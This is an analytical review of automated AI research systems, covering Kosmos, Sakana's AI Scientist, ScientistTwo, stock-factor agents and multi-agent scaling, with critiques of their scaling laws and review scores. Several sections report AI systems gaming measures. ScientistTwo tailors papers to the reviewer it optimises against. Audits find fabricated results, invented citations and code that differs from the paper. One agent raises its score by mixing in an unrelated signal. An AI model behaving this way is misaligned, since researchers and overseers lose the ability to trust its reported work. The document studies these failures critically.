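*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* describes a Kosmos run on data from patients with inflammatory diseases. Kosmos had to find predictors of who would not respond to treatment, and spent about seven hours on 94 subtasks. Its models scored 0.510, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, when tested on groups of patients that were not in the training data. Kosmos also listed genes that might be markers of resistance, and these overlapped significantly with the human team's list. The overlap makes Kosmos's list more plausible, but both lists came from the same data. A judge could still count the list as a valuable finding even though the predictions failed.

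### Kosmos in 2026

The Milken Institute's speaker biography *Samuel Rodriques* credits Kosmos with more than 10,000 novel scientific findings since its launch. It does not correct the figure for false or overlapping findings. Even if 79.4 per cent were accurate, over 2,000 would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automated way to tell whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, so people would have to check the findings. At an hour each, this would take one person nearly five years of full-time work.

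Edison has since redesigned the system, and *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls the original "Legacy Kosmos". The new version keeps a world model but works through a persistent agent that writes code, discusses the research with users and starts other agents as needed. Users can redirect the work at any time, which they could not do during a run of the old system. The number of cycles therefore no longer measures how much work Kosmos has done, and White and colleagues don't report a new scaling measurement. A new study would need a different measure of input, such as computing power, and a record of how much users contributed.

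## The AI Scientist and papers scored by reviewers

Scientists had to read each Kosmos report to count its findings, which limited how many runs anyone could score. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers score each submission, and a language model can imitate those reviewers cheaply. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed both The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, and a model that reviews them. In 2026 the company reported that the papers' scores rise with newer language models and with more computation per paper.

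### From templates to tree search

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist started from a template, a small working experiment that people had coded, such as training a language model on Shakespeare. It proposed about 50 ideas per run, rated each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched a database of papers to discard ideas too close to published work. For each remaining idea, it changed the code, ran up to five experiments, and filled in a blank conference paper section by section.

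*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes this mode and a newer one that needs no template. The extended version, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), has the same eight authors in a different order and gives the details.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced the newer mode to address the original's short-sighted experimentation. People supply only a broad topic, and the system writes its own code and explores a tree of experiments. Each node is one script with its results and plots. If a script crashes or its plots are faulty, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it. It refines promising nodes from among the rest. The search has four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see what each contributes.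 After each stage, a language model chooses the best node as the start of the next. Producing a paper takes from several hours to 15 hours.

### How the reviewer compares with people

Sakana's Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads a paper's text, follows the NeurIPS conference guidelines, and writes five separate reviews. The model then combines them into a score from 1 to 10 and a decision to accept or reject.

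Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's real decisions on submitted papers, including papers from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training. Their human benchmark was a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

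| Judge | Accepts papers that were accepted | Accepts papers that were rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 83% | 52% | 66% |

The overall accuracy is about the same, but the human committee missed half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepted half of the bad ones. This difference matters when most submissions are weak, as AI-generated papers have been. Suppose that 5 papers in 100 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 54 papers, only 4 of them deserving. A human committee would accept about 19, with 2 or 3 deserving.

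A single instruction can greatly change how readily the reviewer accepts papers. When Yamada and colleagues told one version to reject when uncertain, the share of rejected papers it accepted fell from 45 to 18 per cent. When they told it to accept when uncertain, the share rose to 88 per cent. A score from this reviewer is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores from the same model and prompt.

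The comparison may also overstate the reviewer's accuracy. The accepted ICLR papers were final, revised versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so a reviewer could tell some of them apart by polish alone.

Polished writing is a particular concern because the Automated Reviewer isn't given the code or the experimental logs and doesn't search the literature. A newer model that describes the same experiments in better prose can score higher even though the research is no better. Yamada and colleagues examined one paper from the template mode in which the error on a dataset had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a 3.3 per cent improvement. The reviewer raised valid concerns about the paper but only partly identified its real weaknesses, which took specialist knowledge to see. One way to measure the effect of writing would be to have an old and a new model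 write up identical results and compare the scores.

### Three papers at a workshop

Sakana also tried human reviewers. With the organisers' permission, it submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 on the limitations of deep learning. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ideas, experiments and drafts went forward. The scores come from Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*, and the other counts from Yamada and colleagues:

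| Subject | Scores | Average | Ideas | Experiments | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method to help networks combine what they have learned | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Detecting crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| The effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |

The first paper passed the average acceptance threshold and ranked in the top 45 per cent of submissions. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. Sakana withdrew it after review, as agreed in advance, so the organisers never made a final decision. They said they would very probably have accepted it. Sakana's researchers thought that none of the three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

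The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If each of Sakana's three papers had had a 70 per cent chance, at most one would have been accepted about a fifth of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the papers were worse than typical submissions, and three papers are far too few to estimate a success rate.

Sakana's researchers point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without human selection, only at greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that an AI wrote a paper good enough to pass, but it doesn't help with a scaling law, because the selection is also an input. Somebody had to look through 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 drafts to choose the three submissions. A laboratory that wrote ten times as many drafts would need either ten times as much of this labour or a reliable automatic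 substitute. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three papers. After Sakana adjusted the prompt for a workshop, the reviewer accepted only the paper that had passed, but picking one of the three at random would have been right a third of the time.

### What acceptance measures

Acceptance is evidence that a few qualified readers found a paper clear, relevant and interesting enough for a particular venue. Reviewers usually don't rerun the experiments. When Sakana's researchers examined the code behind the successful paper, they found that about 57 per cent of its test examples also appeared in the training data. The accuracy figures may therefore be a poor measure of how the networks handle new problems, which was the paper's subject.

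Peer review is also noisy. The three reviewers of the pest paper gave it scores of 3, 7 and 4. In the NeurIPS experiment, the second committee accepted 17 per cent of the papers that the first had rejected. If each venue had an independent 17 per cent chance of accepting such a paper, an author who sent it to four venues would get it accepted about half the time. The number of acceptances can therefore rise with the number of submissions even if the papers get no better.

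Acceptance also depends partly on the quality of other submissions. If a conference accepts about a third of its submissions each year, a paper of a given quality is less likely to get in as the other submissions improve. An AI system could therefore write better papers every year without raising its acceptance rate. A language model's loss, by contrast, doesn't depend on how other models perform.

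### Scores against release date and compute

Lu and colleagues scored The AI Scientist's papers with the Automated Reviewer and plotted the scores against the release date of the language model that wrote each paper. The plot has 13 labelled points, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, with dates from mid-2023 to mid-2025. Each point is the average score of three papers in the template mode or six in the template-free mode. A single line through the points from both modes slopes upwards and accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Papers by the best models come close to a borderline score for a workshop.

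The *Nature* article describes a "clear trend", while Sakana AI's own announcement calls it "a clear scaling law". The trend is probably real. The reported P value of less than 0.00001 is too small for 13 independent points, which would give about 0.006 with this R². The calculation presumably treats papers by the same model as independent. Even 0.006 would be fairly strong evidence that later models scored higher.

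A release date isn't a quantity of compute, however. Newer models differ from older ones in training compute, but also in their data, their training methods and how long they reason before answering. A slope in points per year can't tell a laboratory how much it would gain from ten times the compute. Models released at the same time can also differ greatly, as Sakana's tests of the template mode show. Developers released all four of these models between May and July 2024. The table combines the results that Yamada and colleagues report for three templates:

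| Model | Papers finished from 154 ideas | Average score | Cost per finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 3.1 | about $9 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 2.7 | about $21 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | 2.7 | about $0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | 1.2 | about $5 |

Llama was the newest of the four models and scored lowest. GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder had the same average score, although a finished GPT-4o paper cost about 50 times as much. GPT-4o failed to turn most of its ideas into papers, partly because it had trouble with the typesetting language, but the averages include only finished papers.

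Sakana's other plot comes closer to a scaling experiment because it holds the model fixed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote papers on the same three ideas with 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes of tree search, and the average score rose from about 3.2 to about 4.0. Each point averages 30 scores from only six papers, each reviewed five times. If the five reviews of a paper mostly agree, the true standard error is up to about twice as large as the plotted one.

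The input also grew by less than the eightfold increase in node counts, because those counts cover only the last two stages of the search. The first two stages were the same for every budget. In the release-date experiment, Sakana allowed 16 or 20 nodes for each of the first two stages. If it used 16 for each here, the total rose from 36 to 64 nodes, which is less than double. A rise in score from 3.2 to 4.0 gives an exponent of about 0.11 for an eightfold increase in nodes, but about 0.39 for an increase from 36 to 64. Leaving out a fixed amount changes the exponent, as it did with the parameter counts behind the Chinchilla law.

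Even a correct exponent would describe only the quality of each paper. With ten times the compute, a laboratory could write ten times as many papers of the same quality, and the average score would not change. The increase in research would depend on how many of the papers repeat each other. Yamada and colleagues found that different runs often produced very similar ideas.

### ScientistTwo and the problem of pleasing a reviewer

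Google's ScientistTwo includes an automated reviewer, ScholarPeer. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems taken from papers accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference. For each problem, the system looks for limitations of the published method and proposes ways to overcome them. It tests ideas on part of the benchmark, runs the promising ones on all of it, and uses the results to suggest further ideas. It then selects the best, runs ablations and drafts a paper. ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and other agents run extra experiments in response. This continues until ScholarPeer's score reaches 8 out of 10 or the allowed rounds run out.

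ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. In those 86 cases, the average gain was 25.2 per cent but the median was 7.7 per cent, because a few very large gains pull up the average. If the other 21 problems count as no gain, the average falls to about 20 per cent. The gains may also be somewhat inflated because the system picked its best idea using the same benchmarks.

An average of percentage gains is hard to interpret because the size of a gain depends on the measure. One of ScientistTwo's methods, DynaSpec-RAG, predicts time series such as electricity use. Compared with the human method, it reduced the average squared error by 2.5 per cent but the average absolute error by only 0.2 per cent.

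The papers' ratings provide a rare test of what happens when a system optimises for its own judge. Besides ScholarPeer, Nam and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in writing the papers. For 49 problems from ICML, they report the average rating and acceptance rate after each round of review:

| Rounds of review | ScholarPeer (used by the system) | Stanford reviewer (held out) |
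|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2, 47% accepted | 5.6, 49% accepted |
| 1 | 6.9, 80% accepted | 5.8, 73% accepted |
| 2 | 7.6, 94% accepted | 5.7, 69% accepted |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, since the held-out reviewer accepted 36 of them instead of 24. The second round raised the ScholarPeer rating by another 0.7 points, while the held-out rating fell by 0.1. ScholarPeer's ratings grew steadily over the rounds, but most of that growth didn't appear in the held-out ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people, or in this case programs, aim for it. The held-out reviewer is also an imperfect check because it too is an AI system, so some changes may raise both ratings without improving the research.

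The choice of reviewer also affects how ScientistTwo's papers compare with human ones. ScholarPeer rated them above the accepted human papers from all three conferences. The Stanford reviewer gave the papers based on NeurIPS problems an average of 5.6, against 5.5 for the human papers, a difference well within chance. For ICLR the averages were 5.4 and 5.2, from only four and five papers. For ICML the human papers scored higher, averaging 6.1 against 5.7, and this was the only one of the three differences too large to attribute to chance. The ICML human papers were spotlights, a distinction given to the best submissions.

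Nine human reviewers rated the 33 ScientistTwo papers on NeurIPS problems 3.0 overall, on a scale where 3 means equal to the human paper. They gave 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks and 2.9 for the method. ScholarPeer had scored the same papers 1.1 points above the human ones, so that lead probably came from ScientistTwo tailoring its papers to ScholarPeer.

Nam and colleagues also tested whether discoveries build on each other, as the flywheel argument predicts. For one problem in splitting text into tokens, they repeatedly gave ScientistTwo its own latest method to improve. The gains were 10.9, 9.6 and 8.2 per cent, each measured against the previous method. The three papers' ratings were 6.5, 5.6 and 7.1, so the paper with the smallest gain received the highest rating. Three rounds on one problem are too few to establish a trend, but researchers could estimate φ, the effect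 of past ideas on new ones, by repeating this kind of test on many problems.

### How much the harness matters

The Stanford reviewer gave three papers from AI Scientist-v2 an average of 2.5, less than half of ScientistTwo's 5.7. The two systems differ in almost everything, so these scores don't establish a scaling trend. ScientistTwo uses newer models, runs for two to three days and costs an average of $3,765 per problem. It also has a different harness, with separate agents for criticism, ablations and replies to reviewers.

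Nam and colleagues replaced the coding agent on the five ICLR problems. ScientistTwo succeeded on four with Claude Code and Opus 4.8, and on three with Google's Antigravity and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, and the test can't separate the effects of the model and the coding harness because both changed together.

Sakana's latest system, The Agentic Scientist, is designed to work with different models and coding agents. Its developers, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), report that ablations suggest reliable research depends on how the agents are coordinated as well as on the underlying model. One agent writes down a hypothesis and a plan before another runs any experiments. The system then checks separately whether the experiment followed the plan and whether the score improved, because a program can score higher for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.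 When the system drafts a research task itself, it also checks that the data for choosing programs are separate from the data for the final evaluation. According to Lange and colleagues, earlier versions were less strict in assessing how ideas were implemented, which could lead to weak validation and overfitting.

Sakana therefore changed its harness while the models were improving. If papers from The Agentic Scientist score higher than those from 2024, the model's release date alone will again be a poor explanation. The system's best result with human reviewers was a paper written with a development version and accepted by a conference on artificial life. That result isn't comparable to the workshop test either, because researchers worked alongside the system and made limited edits.

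### Audits of the code behind the papers

An audit can find faults that reviewers miss because it compares a paper with its code and results. *ScientistOne* (2026) introduced one with four checks: whether rerunning the code reproduces the scores, whether the code obeys the rules of the task, whether the references exist, and whether the paper describes the method that the code implements. The audit covered 15 papers from each of five systems. One paper described higher values as better for a cost that the system was supposed to minimise, so the worst result appeared to be the best. The audit is less fair to Sakana's system because the tasks didn't suit its tree search, and *ScientistOne* advises excluding that system from comparisons on two of the checks.

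Nam and colleagues applied the same audit to ScientistTwo, with and without agents that repair three of the four kinds of fault it looks for:

| Check | Without repair agents | With repair agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reproduced | 50 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |
| Rules broken | 1 of 50 papers | 0 of 49 papers |
| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Description matches code | 39 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |

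Every score could be reproduced, which is impressive. But before repair, more than a fifth of the papers described a method that differed from the code, and neither a reader nor an automated reviewer could easily have noticed this from the manuscript. The perfect results after repair on rules, references and descriptions are weaker evidence, since the agents worked on exactly those faults. The two systems also share some developers. An outside audit with different checks would be a better test, especially of whether the comparisons with human methods were fair.

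*FARS* (2026) describes a larger audit of papers from another fully automated system. Reviewers compared each paper's claims with its code, logs and raw outputs. Of 282 reviews, 64 mentioned faults in experimental design, 22 mentioned invented methods or baselines, 21 mentioned fabricated results, and 16 mentioned invented citations. Reviewers formally recorded a breach of integrity in 16 of the 21 reviews that mentioned fabricated results. These are counts of reviews, so they don't give the share of papers affected if several people reviewed the same paper. The reviewers praised the choice of problems and the competent execution, and most often criticised papers for too little experimental evidence.

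Access to the code can also change the overall verdict. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, discusses ResearchArena, a test of agents based on Claude, Codex and Kimi. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, they rated the best agent's papers as equal to the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also considered the code and results, along with a further assessment by people, showed that this rating was too generous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automated evaluations of Agent Laboratory, a system meant to assist human researchers, also tended to rate its work more highly than people did.

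Audits of code can't establish that an idea is new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 38 per cent of the systems it surveyed include some check for novelty, but none reports independent evidence that the check works. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist can write a paper without noticing that somebody has already explored the idea. However, they also found that it once proposed an idea that a human team later developed more effectively and published in a physics journal. The Automated Reviewer would be little help in telling such cases apart, because it can draw only on the literature its model was trained on.

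## A fitted scaling law for agents searching for stock-ranking signals

A language model scored The AI Scientist's papers. In finance, a program can score an idea by simulating trades on market data that the AI system never saw. Deng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese AI company StepFun, used these simulations to measure how an agent's results improve as it runs more rounds of experiments. They fitted a formula that predicts the result from the number of rounds and the language model's capability.

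### How the agents searched

The agents were looking for factors, which are rules that score every share each day in the hope that high-scoring shares will do better than low-scoring ones. For example, a factor might give high scores to shares that recently fell on days of heavy trading, because investors may have overreacted.

To test a factor, a program simulates a portfolio that buys high-ranked shares, bets against low-ranked ones and pays realistic trading costs. The main measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much returns vary:

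S = √252 · (average daily return) / (standard deviation of daily returns)

Multiplying the daily ratio by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, converts it into a yearly one. The best average yearly ratio in the study was 2.66. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a portfolio with that ratio makes money on about 57 per cent of days.

Deng and colleagues turned 50 ideas from brokers' research reports on Chinese shares into tasks. Each task describes an idea and roughly how to calculate it. The agent writes the code, tests it on past data, works out what went wrong and revises it. All nine language models used the same harness, Claude Code, and worked for ten iterations without knowing when the run would end. Files and notes carried over from one iteration to the next.

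After each iteration, the harness froze a copy of the agent's best factor as a checkpoint. The agents could test their factors only on data from January 2013 to June 2024. A separate program was to score the checkpoints on data from the following two years, and the agents never saw these results. Deng and colleagues ran the whole experiment five times for each model.

They also combined the results into a score, in which a Sharpe ratio of 2.66 earns 100 points. The score falls if groups of shares with higher numbers don't reliably earn more, or if fidelity to the assigned idea averages below 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the nine models, rated each factor's fidelity, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a weighted kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

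### What ten iterations achieved

| Model | Score after 3 | After 6 | After 10 | Sharpe after 3 | Sharpe after 10 | Cost per task for 10 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 67.15 | 83.12 | 92.65 | 1.79 | 2.57 | 39.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.45 | 87.69 | 92.50 | 2.01 | 2.66 | 116.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.35 | 73.51 | 83.44 | 1.74 | 2.27 | 3.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.68 | 60.59 | 71.40 | 1.43 | 2.05 | 56.37 |
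| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 49.58 | 59.95 | 67.97 | 1.32 | 1.83 | 14.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.84 | 58.73 | 60.29 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 26.89 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.35 | 45.27 | 55.99 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 55.86 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.30 | 46.65 | 51.06 | 0.98 | 1.71 | 13.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.89 | 33.54 | 33.46 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 13.02 |

Every model scored higher after ten iterations than after three, and a cheap model with more iterations could beat an expensive one with fewer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 83.44 after ten iterations, at 3.25 yuan per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.45 after three iterations, at 53.03 yuan per task, about 16 times as much.

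Deng and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results that covers eight of the nine models. Those eight ranked in the same order on the index as on Sharpe ratio after three iterations, a rank correlation of 1.00. The index's correlation with the gain between three and ten iterations was 0.48. With eight models, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so it is unclear whether more capable models benefit more from a longer search.

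Deng and colleagues conclude that deeper search can narrow the gap between models. It did for some pairs, but the gap in Sharpe ratio between the strongest and weakest of the eight models widened from 1.34 to 1.62.

The agents' notes help explain why some models gained more than others from extra iterations. In one task, Claude Opus 5 doubled the number of past days its factor used. Trading fell by 31 per cent, but the return before costs also fell by 20 per cent. It dropped that setting and changed how often the factor was updated and what it measured, which raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.37 to 2.57. DeepSeek-V3.1 spent the early iterations of another task drawing economic conclusions from weak results. Those conclusions had no basis because its code had selected the last 20 shares in the table instead of the last 20 days, an error it discovered in the fifth iteration.

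An agent can raise the Sharpe ratio without improving the assigned idea. MiniMax-M3 raised one factor's ratio from 0.18 to 0.86 by mixing in an unrelated signal based on the tendency of fallen shares to recover. Claude Opus 5 rejected a similar shortcut and submitted a factor with a ratio of 3.36 instead of 3.87. Even so, the average fidelity rating was lower after ten iterations than after three for eight of the nine models, including Claude Opus 5. The scaling formula predicts only the Sharpe ratio, so gains from such drift count as progress.

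### The formula and its fit

For the eight models with a capability rating, Deng and colleagues fitted:

Q = 26.383 + 0.430·C* − 25.588·b^(−0.020)

Q is the average Sharpe ratio and b is the number of iterations. C* is the model's capability, measured in standard deviations above or below the average of the eight models. The last term shrinks as b grows, so Q rises towards a plateau of 26.383 + 0.430·C*. For a model of average capability, the formula gives 1.35 after three iterations and 1.95 after ten.

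The formula explains 92.7 per cent of the variation among 24 points, one for each model at each of three, six and ten iterations. Differences in model capability account for about 70 percentage points of this, and the number of iterations for about 23.

Deng and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts a new model's results by leaving out each of the eight models in turn and refitting the formula to the other seven. The typical error was 0.193, about a third of the average gain between three and ten iterations. Most claims about AI scientists lack such a test of prediction, but this one doesn't show whether the formula would hold for longer runs.

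As a small test of that, a logarithmic curve through the eight models' published average results at three and six iterations predicts an average of 1.93 at ten, close to the actual 1.95. The method is less reliable for individual models. It predicts 1.55 for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose actual result was 1.05.

### Three curves through the same points

With an exponent as small as 0.020, a power law is almost indistinguishable from a logarithm over this range. Deng and colleagues also fitted a logarithm, and its errors matched the power law's to three decimals, both on the fitted data and on the models left out of the fit. A logarithm has no plateau, so we can't tell from the data whether the plateau in the formula exists.

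They can't rule out a much lower plateau either. The table compares the published formula with two alternatives that give the same values at three and ten iterations, all for a model of average capability:

| Iterations | Published formula (plateau 26.4) | Logarithm (no plateau) | Power law with exponent −0.5 (plateau 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
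| 100 | 3.05 | 3.09 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 4.10 | 4.23 | 2.60 |

The actual average at six iterations was 1.69, which fits the first two curves slightly better. But refitting the formula with an exponent of −0.5 would raise its typical error only from 0.138 to about 0.140. The choice of curve matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for 1,000 iterations, because under the last curve nearly all of the possible improvement comes in the first hundred.

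The fit covers three to ten iterations, about half an order of magnitude, whereas Kaplan's language-model law covers eight orders of magnitude of compute. Deng and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of the ten iterations but fitted only three of them, and using all ten would help.

The published plateau has little practical meaning. For Claude Opus 5, C* is 1.36, so the plateau is about 27. To get halfway there, the last term of the formula has to fall to about 13.5:

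25.588·b^(−0.020) = 13.5, so b = (25.588/13.5)^50 ≈ 10^14

At one iteration per second, that would take about three million years. Claude Opus 5's highest Sharpe ratio on any single task was 5.81.

The result also depends on treating all iterations as equal. Claude Opus 5's first three iterations cost about 18 yuan each, the next three 5 each and the last four 12 each. From the third iteration to the tenth, its total cost therefore grew 2.2-fold while the number of iterations grew 3.3-fold. A law based on cost would show a faster rise than one based on iterations, and the difference would vary from model to model.

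### Whether the results come from unseen data

A more serious doubt concerns the numbers behind the fit. The agents could see only development data, and they recorded the Sharpe ratios they obtained on it in their notes. Four of these figures, including −0.275, 0.332 and 0.855 from MiniMax-M3, also appear in the task-by-task results, which are supposed to come from the later, unseen period. A factor would hardly ever have the same ratio to three decimals in two different periods. Deng and colleagues don't explain the matches.

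The results for Claude Opus 5 raise the same suspicion. On at least 49 of the 50 tasks, its Sharpe ratio never fell from one recorded checkpoint to the next, although it changed 55 times. An agent that keeps its best factor so far would produce this pattern on data it can see, but on unseen data some revisions should lower the ratio. If each change had a 10 per cent chance of lowering it, 55 improvements in a row would happen about three times in a thousand.

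The task-by-task figures cover one of the five runs for each model. For Qwen3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, the averages of these figures at three and six iterations match the published averages exactly. The formula may therefore be based on a single run per model, scored on the data the agents were using to improve their factors. In that case, part of the rise would be the gain any search makes by keeping the best of many tries, as in ASI-Arch. Publishing the results for both periods side by side would show whether this is so.

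### Changing the model halfway

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a good start matters more than a good finish. They had one model work for three iterations and then gave its factor, notes and test results to another model for the remaining seven:

| First three iterations | Last seven iterations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | 92.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.41 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | GLM-5.3 | 72.28 |
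| Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.06 |

They take the 4-point difference between the two mixed runs as evidence that the early work has a lasting effect. But GLM-5.3 was about 33 points behind after the weaker model's start and made up nearly all of that, so the experiment also shows how much a strong model can recover from a weak start.

The 4-point difference may not be reliable. The mixed runs differed by only 0.049 in Sharpe ratio, and more than half of the difference in score comes from the fidelity ratings. If the gap in Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 0.5 across tasks, the average over 50 tasks would have a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the observed gap. Deng and colleagues tried only one pair of models and one switch point, so other pairs might show a different pattern.

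### One long search or several short ones

Deng and colleagues compared a sequential search of ten iterations with five independent searches of two iterations each, keeping the factor that looked best on the development data:

| Model | Score, one long search | Score, five short searches | Sharpe, one long search | Sharpe, five short searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.44 | 89.80 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
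| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 67.97 | 73.00 | 1.83 | 1.94 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 55.99 | 61.57 | 1.61 | 1.64 |

Parallel search scored higher than sequential search for all three models, probably because a long search can get stuck on a poor starting idea. Short searches also had less time to drift from the assigned idea. Only the sequential scores include a deduction for fidelity, and that deduction accounts for most of the difference for MiniMax-M3.

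The comparison may favour parallel search because it is based on iterations instead of money. Early iterations can cost more, since the agent has to read the instructions and write its first code. Ten early iterations with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at the average price of its first three, would cost about 4.8 yuan. That is still very cheap, but nearly 50% more than the 3.25 yuan for one long search.

The scaling formula describes only the sequential runs. Since parallel search did better with the same number of iterations, the formula can't predict the best result available for a given budget. A fuller law would need separate terms for the length of each search and the number of searches, and would have to let the best balance between the two vary with the budget.

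### Choosing among several attempts

Parallel search works only if something can pick out the best attempt. In factor research a trading simulation does this, but many tasks have no such test. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to judge their own work. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks in web search, coding, reasoning and using other software tools. Ten models from 2025 had to choose from one large set of tools without being told what kind of task they faced.

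Allowing agents up to four attempts per task raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by about half on average. But the agents often failed to recognise which attempt was right, so their final answers improved much less and sometimes got worse. Li and colleagues call this the verification gap. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge didn't close the gap, and GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the attempts than the models that made them.

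To make searches longer, the harness prompted any agent that tried to finish to continue until it had used a set amount of text. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. Agents sometimes lost answers they would have found in a shorter run. Asking them to summarise their progress or giving them feedback from GPT-5 produced curves of much the same shape, although the feedback raised the scores.

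Li and colleagues place the plateau at the point where adding more text no longer brings a statistically significant gain. For Qwen3-235B on web search, that was 112,000 tokens. The test of the next step, to 128,000, gave a lower bound of −4.5 percentage points, which doesn't exclude a small gain. With more tasks, the same test might detect such a gain and place the plateau further out. Under this definition, the plateau's location therefore depends partly on the size of the benchmark.

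Deng and colleagues' agents had an easier situation because they received a numerical score after every test and kept notes in files, so they didn't need to hold the whole history in the text the model was reading. This may be why all nine models improved between three and ten iterations while many of the agents in General AgentBench did not.

### When more agents help

Several agents can also work on one task together, but whether this helps depends on the task, according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The study compares single agents with four kinds of team at equal budgets, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. The best kind of team, in which agents debate their answers, succeeded on 47.7 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 46.6 per cent for single agents.

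Despite this near-tie, results differed widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. One agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and a team of independent agents did worst, scoring 70.0 per cent lower. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall, each step following from the last. A team might assign the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was needed.

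Independent agents did badly in the team study but well in Deng and colleagues' parallel searches. Both studies divided the budget among the agents. In the team study, a program joined the agents' outputs without checking them, whereas Deng and colleagues used a simulation to choose the winner.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also proposes that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents tends to worsen performance. The evidence is thin. Three of the six benchmarks were below that threshold, and only financial analysis showed a large gain from teamwork. On a test of office tasks, which was above the threshold, single agents succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and debating teams did 5.6 per cent better.

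The number of agents matters as well. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked earlier, and teams with a coordinator gained little beyond five. The explanation offered is that agents spend more and more of the budget on talking to each other. A fitted power law relates the number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

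T = 2.72·(n + 0.5)^1.724

The fitted law predicts 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent needed about seven. With the study's average budget of 4,800 tokens, that would cut each turn from about 670 tokens to about 30, too few for much reasoning. The number of turns also depends on how a team is organised. With three agents, independent teams took 11.4 turns and debating teams took 26.1. According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, most research on software teams examines either the number of agents or how efficiently they communicate, and seldom how the two interact.

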